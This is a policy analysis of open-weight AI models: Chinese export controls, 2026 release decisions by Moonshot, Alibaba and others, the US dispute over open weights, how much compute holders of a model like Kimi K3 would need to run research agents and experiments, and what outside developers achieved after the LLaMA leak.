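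*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, describes the ban on malicious-code technology more narrowly, as covering only technology that passes set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. On either reading, Beijing could stop the release of a research-capable model because of its hacking ability, without making a rule about AI research.

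The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but the requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says this includes licensing model weights for use abroad, and warns companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as already in force. On 20 November, Akin still described the scope of both the controls and the registration requirement as unsettled.

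The uncertainty may weaken one motive for publishing, because foreign developers have less reason to build on a series of models that Beijing might cut off. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the doubts that the draft controls create for Indian businesses about future releases and commercial use.

### What the companies did in 2026

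Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight models. In spring 2026 the company kept its strongest model proprietary for the first time, and in November Ding and Anderson reported that it had launched the latest edition of its flagship series without releasing the weights. Transpacifica attributed the spring decision to company strategy rather than government influence, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept releasing weights. Alibaba has enough computing power to supply some of Moonshot's, so it has less need for other companies to serve its users. ByteDance also keeps its top products closed.

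Financial pressure could push others the same way. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would be the first to struggle for funding, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effects would show in their models three to nine months later. Moonshot was not struggling for funding by October. The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had completed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and was aiming to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027. A listing would bring in more money, but also shareholders who might question giving away the company's main product.

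Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was an early test of the October draft. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold. Moonshot announced it a week after the draft came out, promised to publish the weights, and did so on 4 November despite the draft and the registration duty. The release does not prove a lasting commitment to openness, because the proposed controls exempt technology that is already public. As ChinaTalk had pointed out, this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

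Moonshot also published a weaker model than it could have, by removing cybersecurity data from the training. The released version solved 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's internal hacking tests, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

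Developers might try to remove research ability in the same way, but this would hurt their business more, because customers largely want models that can write code and carry out long technical tasks. Moonshot advertises these skills. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives Moonshot's published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which include 36.5% on PostTrainBench, the test of improving a small language model, against 44.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published this score and released the model's weights, so it does not yet regard AI research ability as a reason to keep a model private.

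DeepSeek's December policy on risk assessments is the clearest sign that Chinese developers' practice of releasing weights could change. The Chinese government could also bind every Chinese developer with a single rule, including any that still wanted to release weights.

### The American dispute

Kimi K3 also started an argument in Washington over open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation. Officials also considered making it harder for American companies to use Chinese weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

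The technology industry objected in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft organised the letter, and its 235 signatories included Nvidia and Amazon. The letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. It says open weights let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. It also defends distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

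Google and OpenAI signed the letter after first holding back, but their signatures are weak evidence of how they would act. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that OpenAI is said to still be lobbying against open weights. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, dismissed the letter because it required its signatories to give up nothing. He also rejected its safety argument, which he thinks applies far better to true open-source software, whose code many people can inspect, than to published weights.

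Anthropic did not sign the letter, and three days after its date the company published a response by Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

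Besides tighter chip controls and action against distillation, Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. He concedes that the tests would work only if they were global, including in China. He thinks Chinese participation may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. This proposal matters most for the scenario because a test before release is the last chance to stop the weights from spreading.

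The White House, by contrast, told American AI companies on 4 August that it would leave open-weight models, including Chinese ones, out of its new testing programme. Under the programme, developers voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities to the government before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open-weight models might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability.

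Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. In September the administration had still not released the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Two bills introduced in Congress that summer would also do little to stop the release of weights. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large providers to be able to shut a model down or cut off customers in a crisis. It covers only models that a company hosts. Mowshowitz supports the bill but notes that advocates of open models will worry that a later change to the definition could extend it to open models, whose developers would have no way to comply.

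The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would create federal duties similar to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and permanently override the states' laws. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and very large AI spending. Mowshowitz had not yet read the whole bill. He cites an early analysis that found it would not end open release, although the regulator could move the thresholds. He argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

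None of these American measures would directly prevent a Chinese developer from releasing weights. Sanctions or a ban on use would shrink the market abroad and make releasing them less rewarding. Tighter chip controls might delay the training of a research-capable model, which would affect the lag behind closed labs more than the decision to release.

### If Chinese developers stopped

Developers outside China publish weights too. Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, and Amazon released Ergo in December. Meta and the French company Mistral have also released open-weight models, Muse Glimmer and Mistral Large 4. Lambert also lists Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron and models from the start-up Arcee AI. Lambert expects American open models to start regaining ground in adoption in early 2027.

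Some of these companies have a motive that Moonshot lacks. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computing power, so both can earn more when their customers have good free models to run. Mowshowitz thinks this motive explains much of the industry's support for the July letter. Unlike most of the Chinese developers' motives, it would grow stronger as models became able to do research, because people who had the weights would need hardware for that work.

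Governments might also pay for open models. Lambert expects more governments to do so as they realise how much they would otherwise depend on one or a few companies. He argues that if the United States banned open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and publish one. The US government has shown interest in supporting American open models. According to Mowshowitz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met several laboratories in July to discuss how these models could match China's.

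Safety concerns could also deter these developers from releasing weights. Thinking Machines Lab favours staged releases, and Lambert expects each stronger closed model to prompt new demands that nobody ever release an open-weight equivalent. No developer, Chinese or American, has yet had to decide whether to release the weights of a model that can do most AI research.

Losing the Chinese models would still lengthen the lag. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models would have been about six months behind in early December 2026, instead of three, if only American developers had been releasing them.

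## How much computing power the holders of a model need

A server that can run one copy of a large open-weight model costs hundreds of dollars a day to rent. Running thousands of copies as researchers takes hundreds or thousands of chips, and training a better model can occupy a large data centre. A holder doing research has to divide its chips between inference compute, which runs the agents, and experiment compute, which tests their ideas.

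### Running one copy

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the published files at 1.56 terabytes. They are larger because Moonshot uses more than four bits for some parameters. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about a fiftieth of them.

All of Kimi K3 has to fit in the chips' memory, although only a small part of it is used at a time. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, the model contains 896 sub-networks called experts and selects 16 of them for each token (a short piece of text). About 104 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, are used in each step, so K3 takes little computation to run for its size.

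One server with eight Nvidia B300 chips is enough to run Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3*, SGLang's guide to using the model with a free program. A holder using Nvidia's older H100 chips or Huawei's Ascend chips needs four eight-chip servers. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more chips, which suits a company with many users better than a holder who wants to run a single copy.

### Running copies as researchers

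No one has published a figure for how many research agents K3 can support on a given number of chips, but tests with coding agents allow a rough estimate:

1. *Speed.* SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second. Most of the 6,083 are input, because a coding agent sends its working history back to the model with every request.
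2. *Size of a request.* The coding sessions in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* contain 613 billion tokens in 3.41 million requests, or about 180,000 tokens per request.
3. *Pace.* The median reply is 444 tokens, which takes nine seconds to write at 50 tokens a second. The agent then has to run a command and collect the result. Assume that a busy agent makes one request every 30 seconds. It uses 6,000 tokens a second, so one chip supports one busy agent.
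4. *Waiting.* An agent whose experiments take longer might make one request every five minutes. One chip then supports ten such agents, if there is enough memory to keep their histories at hand.
5. *Price.* SemiAnalysis gives a retail rent of $3.00 per chip per hour, or $72 a day.

The table applies these figures to four holders. The numbers of chips are assumptions, and every chip is running agents.

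| Holder | B300 chips | Busy agents | Agents that mostly wait | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single server | 8 | 8 | 80 | $576 |
| University cluster | 64 | 64 | 640 | $4,608 |
| Funded start-up | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | $72,000 |
| Frontier laboratory | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $7.2 million |

Anthropic reports running roughly 30,000 agents at once. Running that many on K3 would take 30,000 chips and $2.2 million a day if all the agents were busy, or 3,000 chips and $216,000 a day if they mostly waited. The start-up could therefore run between a thirtieth and a third as many agents as Anthropic. This comparison assumes that Anthropic's models cost about as much to run as K3. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts K3 in the same size range as Claude Mythos and Fable 5, but Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes.

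The estimate depends most on a guess about how often an agent calls the model, but also on the type of chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports 1,622 tokens a second on AMD's chip, so a busy agent would need almost four of these chips. Throughput is lower still on a system poorly suited to the model. When the cloud company Lambda ran K3 on two servers with Nvidia's B200 chips, 32 simultaneous requests received only about nine tokens a second each.

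Small customers may also pay more than the table assumes. Hyperstack's K3 set-up cost $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day, even at the discounted rate for capacity that the provider can take back.

### Why the agents also need experiments

In a few minutes, an agent can suggest a better way to train models. Testing the suggestion requires training a model that way, usually a small one first. If the model's holder has too few chips for these tests, extra agents mostly add to a queue of untested ideas.

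The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, a fifth of the threshold in Beijing's draft export rules. Suppose a B300 completes 10^15 useful operations a second, well below its rated maximum, and a holder wants to test an idea at a thousandth of full scale. The next table shows how long the test and a full training run would take if each holder used all its chips.

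| Holder | Test at a thousandth of full scale | Full training run |
|---|---|---|
| Single server | 29 days | 79 years |
| University cluster | 3.6 days | 10 years |
| Funded start-up | 5.6 hours | 231 days |
| Frontier laboratory | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days |

The university cluster could support 64 busy agents or complete about two of these tests a week, but not both at once. Its agents would have to run much smaller tests or do work that needs little model training, such as making existing code run faster.

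The full run would cost about $17 million in chip rent, but a developer normally spends far more on experiments than on the final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. At that ratio, the whole programme would cost about $170 million and take the start-up more than six years. The start-up can run plenty of researchers, but unless they find much cheaper methods, it can't train a comparable successor from scratch before the model is obsolete.

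Holders can modify the model with much less computing power. LMSYS (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train a small set of extra weights for K3. This raised the model's score on a school mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. A model as strong as K3 would normally score higher before this training, so the run may mostly have adapted it to the test conditions. It still shows that a holder can specialise the model in half a day.

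### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Economists disagree about how far a developer with plenty of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. They often describe the problem with this production function:

research output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour by people or AI, and a is the weight on compute. The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

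The elasticity σ measures how much a developer changes its mix of inputs when their prices change. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the developer uses σ% more compute per researcher. If chips halve in price while salaries stay the same, a developer with σ = 2 would use four times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 0.5, it would use only 1.4 times as much, because extra chips are of little use without extra people.

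When σ is below 1, adding labour without adding compute can raise research output only up to a limit. In the table, output starts at 1, labour and compute have equal weight, and compute stays fixed.

| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
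| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | None |

The start-up has 1% of the laboratory's chips, so the ceiling on its research pace is 1% as high. With unlimited AI labour, it would reach at most 6% of the laboratory's pace before automation if ρ is −0.4, and at most 32% if ρ is −0.2. A small difference in ρ therefore determines whether a holder with few chips could ever do research on a scale that matters to the leaders.

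### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Davidson was replying to Epoch AI, which had used an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing to conclude that a shortage of compute would soon end any acceleration driven by software alone.

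Davidson's main objection is that this result implies an implausibly low ceiling, with trillions of superintelligent researchers speeding up AI progress only about sixfold. He thinks they could achieve a much larger speedup by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has far less to gain from such changes. The factory studies also cover small changes in the number of workers per machine, often only a factor of two, and leave out workers who become cleverer or think faster.

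Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson answers that the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. He adds that AI research has several routes to progress, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck.

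Davidson calls his article a rough research note. His view of the ceiling is a judgement based on thinking through what AI researchers could do and talking to people in the field. He gives only a 10 to 40% chance of a large software-driven acceleration, which he defines as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, without extra hardware.

His argument is less encouraging for a small holder of a model than for a laboratory. The ceilings in the table assume a reasonable balance between people and chips at the start. A university that already has too few chips for its good students' experiments gains less from another thousand researchers than a company with idle chips does.

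### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity, σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. With ordinary compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

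The low estimate rests on the weak assumption that every company in every year divided its spending between research and training as OpenAI did in 2024, one part to three. Whitfill and Wu had only that one figure. They acknowledge that applying it throughout in effect fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so their data cannot show what happens when that number changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate in which experiments took a far larger share of OpenAI's compute that year, though it may define experiments more broadly. The high estimate does not fix the number of experiments, but it does not account for the growing size of a useful experiment. The low and high estimates both come from only 27 observations.

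Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

The newest estimate, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), deals with a different bottleneck, the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and leaves out experiment compute. In his model, research accelerates by itself only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip both grow fast enough. Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself because it spreads the same chips over more tasks, and neither is greater efficiency, because research still has to wait for people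 to do the tasks that AI can't.

Tadepalli measures how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The threshold for acceleration is 1, and his central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. His model leaves out the need for experiments, so it can't settle Davidson's dispute with Epoch. A real laboratory could meet both conditions and still run short of chips for testing.

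Someone holding K3 can probably use AI labour to replace some experiments with better planning and smaller tests, but nobody has shown that it can replace most of them. The holder will probably make faster progress on software and fine-tuning, which need few large experiments, than on new training methods whose benefits can be confirmed only at scale.

### Cheaper work on the same chips

Holders of a model need less hardware as software improves. Tadepalli's central estimate is that the work AI does per unit of compute, on tasks it can already do, multiplies by about 2.5 each year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He combines one estimate based on the prices of open-weight models with three based on training, so the figure is only approximate for running agents. At that rate, the university cluster's 64 busy agents would do the work of 160 after a year on the same chips.

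Some published speed gains would not increase the number of agents this much. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that K3 wrote 370 tokens a second for one user, up from 118, when a small model drafted text for K3 to check. OpenZeka tested K3 on a B300 server and found that drafting helped when there were few users, but recommended turning it off above 16 simultaneous requests. Drafting therefore helps a holder with one urgent job more than a holder running hundreds of agents.

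Smaller models reduce the computing power needed even further. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, less than half as many as K3. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 coding sessions with it at once on eight B300 chips, although many of them were probably waiting at any moment. A holder could distil K3 into a smaller model for routine coding and keep the original for planning and difficult decisions. The smaller model would probably do worse on unfamiliar problems, so this approach would save the most computing power on tasks where a program can check the smaller model's work.

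### Rented, pooled and stolen chips

A holder without a server can pay for each request. Moonshot's own service charges $0.30 per million tokens for input it has recently processed, $3 for new input and $15 for output. If 99% of the input is repeated, as in the sessions SemiAnalysis collected, a busy agent costs about $190 a day. That is 2.6 times the estimated cost on a rented chip, but the customer can start with a single agent and stop at any time.

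Renting also lets a start-up use a thousand chips for a month without buying them. But renting does not add to the supply of chips, and Moonshot ran short of capacity within three days of launching K3. If thousands of holders tried to rent at once, prices would rise and the best-funded holders would get most of the supply. Cloud companies can also refuse customers, so it is easier to deny a holder rented chips than chips it owns.

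A hundred universities with one B300 server each could run about 800 busy agents by pooling their hardware, because each agent can work separately and share its results later. Training one large model together would be much harder, since the servers would have to exchange updates constantly over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers with gaming computers would have this difficulty just running K3, because about 50 of their graphics cards would have to work together to hold one copy.

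Criminals could use stolen cloud accounts for a while, but running a thousand chips would add $72,000 a day to the account owner's bill, which the owner would soon notice. A thief might hide the use of a few servers for longer. Those servers could run a few hundred agents that spend most of their time waiting, but they would be too few for a serious training programme.

### What export controls can limit

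The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which reduces the number of agents and experiments that Chinese developers can run. The restrictions don't stop a Chinese holder from running K3. SGLang's guide covers Huawei's chips, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot tested the model on chips from several vendors. A company with 32 of Huawei's Ascend chips can load K3, though the guide doesn't list how many agents they would support.

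People in any country can download published weights, but export controls on chips apply only to particular countries. A university in Germany or a start-up in California can download K3 and buy Nvidia's chips for it. If a Chinese company can't buy the chips it needs, it may be able to rent them from a data centre in another country, unless the rules cover remote use.

Controls are more effective against large projects than small ones. A buyer who wants 64 restricted chips is far more likely to get them through a reseller unnoticed than one who wants 100,000. Tighter rules could therefore keep some Chinese developers from training a successor while having little effect on how many people worldwide could run agents.

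### How many holders could do serious research

Suppose serious research takes 64 chips for agents and another 64 for experiments. At $3 an hour each, 128 chips cost about $9,200 a day, or $3.4 million a year. A holder with that many chips could test about two ideas a week at a thousandth of full scale, and many more at smaller scales.

There is no public count of organisations with that much hardware to spare, so this estimate starts from the number of large developers. About a dozen companies outside the leading closed laboratories publish large open-weight models. The estimate assumes that each can afford the $170 million programme described above, and that the number of organisations able to meet a cost is inversely proportional to the cost, a pattern that roughly fits the sizes of companies. On these assumptions, about 600 organisations could afford serious research, which costs a fiftieth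 as much as the full programme. Many would lack the staff or have other uses for their chips. If between 10% and 50% took it up, 60 to 300 holders could do serious research at release.

By Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency gains would cut the computing power needed for the same work by a factor of 2.5 after a year. On the same assumptions, 150 to 750 holders could then do it. With his full range of factors, 1.5 to 7.5, the number could be anywhere from 90 to 2,250.

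The central estimates are that between 1% and 6% of 5,000 holders would have enough computing power for serious research at release, and between 3% and 15% a year later. The argument's fourth premise, that the outcome depends on thousands of separate decisions, is therefore too strong for serious research in the first year. The number of holders able to do it is more likely to be in the hundreds, which is still far more than the handful of laboratories that made the agreement.

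## What outside developers achieved after the LLaMA leak

In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant for approved researchers. Outside developers began modifying it within days. Their work is the best evidence of what many independent people do with a capable model, though it's hard to isolate the leak's effect. ChatGPT was three months old, and interest in language models was already growing rapidly. University teams could also have applied to Meta for the weights, so some of the projects might have happened without the leak.

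### From the leak to QLoRA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence allowed only noncommercial research, and the company would grant access case by case. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. Meta estimated that it had used 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about five months to develop the models.

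On 3 March a download link for LLaMA appeared on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy disappeared from GitHub, but by then people had shared the files widely.

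LLaMA was hard to use because it needed an expensive graphics card and continued text instead of following instructions. Outside developers made progress on both problems within ten days of the leak.

Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published the program *llama.cpp* (2023) on 10 March. It ran the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the file from about 13.5 gigabytes to 4. Gerganov wrote it in an evening and barely tested it. In his original notes, which peberanek (2026) quotes in *Minimalistický počátek projektu llama.cpp*, he warned that the text typically became much worse after 30 to 40 tokens. Other people then got it running on smaller devices. On 11 March, Willison recorded a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, producing one token every ten seconds. A Pixel 6 phone took 26 seconds per token on 13 March, and an older Pixel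 took one second the next day.

Also on 13 March, a Stanford group released *Alpaca*, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group started with 175 examples written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them in three hours, for less than $100. Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The group acknowledged that this evaluation was limited and that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003.

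A team from several universities released Vicuna on 30 March 2023. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, for about $300 (LMSYS, *Vicuna*, 2023). They had GPT-4 mark answers to 80 questions and announced that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. That figure is the ratio of the two models' total marks, 638 to 693, so it doesn't mean that Vicuna could do 90% of what ChatGPT could. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer to 55% of the questions. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and said Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics.

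In May, researchers at the University of Washington cut the chip memory needed to fine-tune the largest LLaMA from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, so that one chip was enough. Their method, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), compresses the original weights to 4 bits, freezes them, and trains a small set of added weights. They trained their best model, Guanaco, for 24 hours on one chip, and its score on the Vicuna benchmark was 99.3% of ChatGPT's.

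Guanaco was still far behind the best closed model. In a tournament on the same questions, GPT-4 led it by 326 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 87% of comparisons. GPT-4 was also the judge, which may have helped it. Dettmers and colleagues warned that such chatbot tests were not trustworthy. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes their method, QLoRA, as a standard technique among people who work with LLaMA.

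The table compares the chip time for each fine-tuned model with the time Meta needed to train the model underneath it.

| Fine-tuned model | Meta's training (chip-hours) | Outsiders' fine-tuning (chip-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, from LLaMA-7B | 82,432 | 24 | About 3,400 to 1 |
| Vicuna, from LLaMA-13B | 135,168 | About 192 | About 700 to 1 |
| Guanaco, from LLaMA-65B | 1,022,362 | 24 | About 43,000 to 1 |

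The ratios are only rough. They leave out what OpenAI spent on the models whose answers Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on, and the Guanaco comparison involves different types of chip.

### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, thought these projects showed that the large laboratories would lose. He circulated a memo inside the company in early April, according to Fortune (2023). The memo leaked, and SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

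Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Because a fine-tuning run cost about $100 and took less than a day, almost anyone with an idea could try it and share the result for others to improve. Sernau expected these small improvements to add up until they outweighed the advantage of a larger model, while a laboratory that retrained a giant model from scratch would lose its earlier improvements. He also doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

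The memo made a good case on cost and speed. Its claim about quality was weaker because it relied on tests like Vicuna's. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect", but he gave more weight to Koala, a model from the University of California, Berkeley, whose developers had asked people to compare it with ChatGPT. Those people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

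Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they had asked.

### Why people's ratings and targeted tests disagreed

Later in May, Koala's seven developers and a colleague published the most important reply, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

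On tests with known right answers, however, fine-tuning on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations did not improve factual knowledge, coding or general problem-solving, and sometimes made the model worse. The next table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of conversations | 10 | 15 |
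| 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The narrow training closed almost two-thirds of the larger model's gap, but only for this kind of question.

The raters had mostly been responding to style. The original LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, which rose to 81% after the most training. Its tone also became almost as authoritative as ChatGPT's. When asked about a machine-learning method, the imitation gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker without expertise could easily miss the error. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', so using an AI judge did not solve the problem.

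Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the base model mattered most. Using a larger LLaMA improved test results, while adding more imitation data hardly helped. They trained on about a thousandth as much text as is used in a model's original training, which is enough to change how it answers but too little to give it ChatGPT's knowledge.

They tried only fairly simple imitation, using models with up to 13 billion parameters, and noted that reinforcement learning might do better. Their results are strong evidence against the memo's assessment of the 2023 chatbots, but weaker evidence about later methods.

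### How long it took to match GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day after Alpaca came out. In April 2024, Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched the original GPT-4 on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. But style can sway Arena voters, as it did the crowd workers. A safer date for open-weight models catching up is July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which matched the best closed models on a wide range of tests.

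It therefore took 13 to 16 months, and it was done by companies that trained their own large models. No one did it sooner by making a series of $100 improvements to the leaked model. Meta used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1-405B, eight times as many chips as for the first LLaMA, and faster ones.

### Adapting a model and advancing its ability

After the leak, outside developers were extremely good at *adapting* LLaMA, which means making it cheaper to run, easier to use or better at a particular job. They did not *advance* ability beyond what closed laboratories already had, which would have meant producing a model that could do things no available model could do before.

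Outside developers did advance methods. QLoRA was new research that anyone could use, including the large laboratories. It built on LoRA, a technique Microsoft researchers had published in 2021 for training small matrices added to a model. So someone who holds a model's weights can make a real discovery without producing a leading model.

The copies of DeepSeek-R1 are a harder test of this distinction, because they used reinforcement learning. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its main training method, but did not release the training code or data. Within days Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle with a model of 3 billion parameters, for less than $30. In February another Berkeley group spent about $4,500 further training a model half that size, which DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. The model's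 score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, slightly above that of OpenAI's o1-preview.

In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University improved DeepSeek's training method. DeepSeek had used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 47% on AIME. With the new version, called DAPO, the same base model reached 50% in half as many training steps. The researchers published their code and data.

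These results go beyond the imitations of 2023 because the models learned from their own checked answers. But the gains were in mathematics and puzzles, and ByteDance is a large company, not a small outsider. In Cloutier and colleagues' comparison across several benchmarks, the open-weight model that caught up with o1-preview was DeepSeek's own update of R1.

Outside developers have so far mainly adapted the models of 2026, too. LMSYS took 12 hours to train Kimi K3 to do far better on a mathematics competition, and developers of the free program vLLM tripled the model's speed for a single user. The open-weight models that led Epoch's index between January 2025 and July 2026 came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which all train their own large models.

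### If the model could do the research

Few people had the skills for this work in 2023, and most of those who downloaded LLaMA could not have done it. Gerganov had already adapted OpenAI's speech-recognition model to run on ordinary computers before he wrote llama.cpp, and the other main projects came from strong university groups. People who downloaded a research-capable model would have the model itself to do the skilled work.

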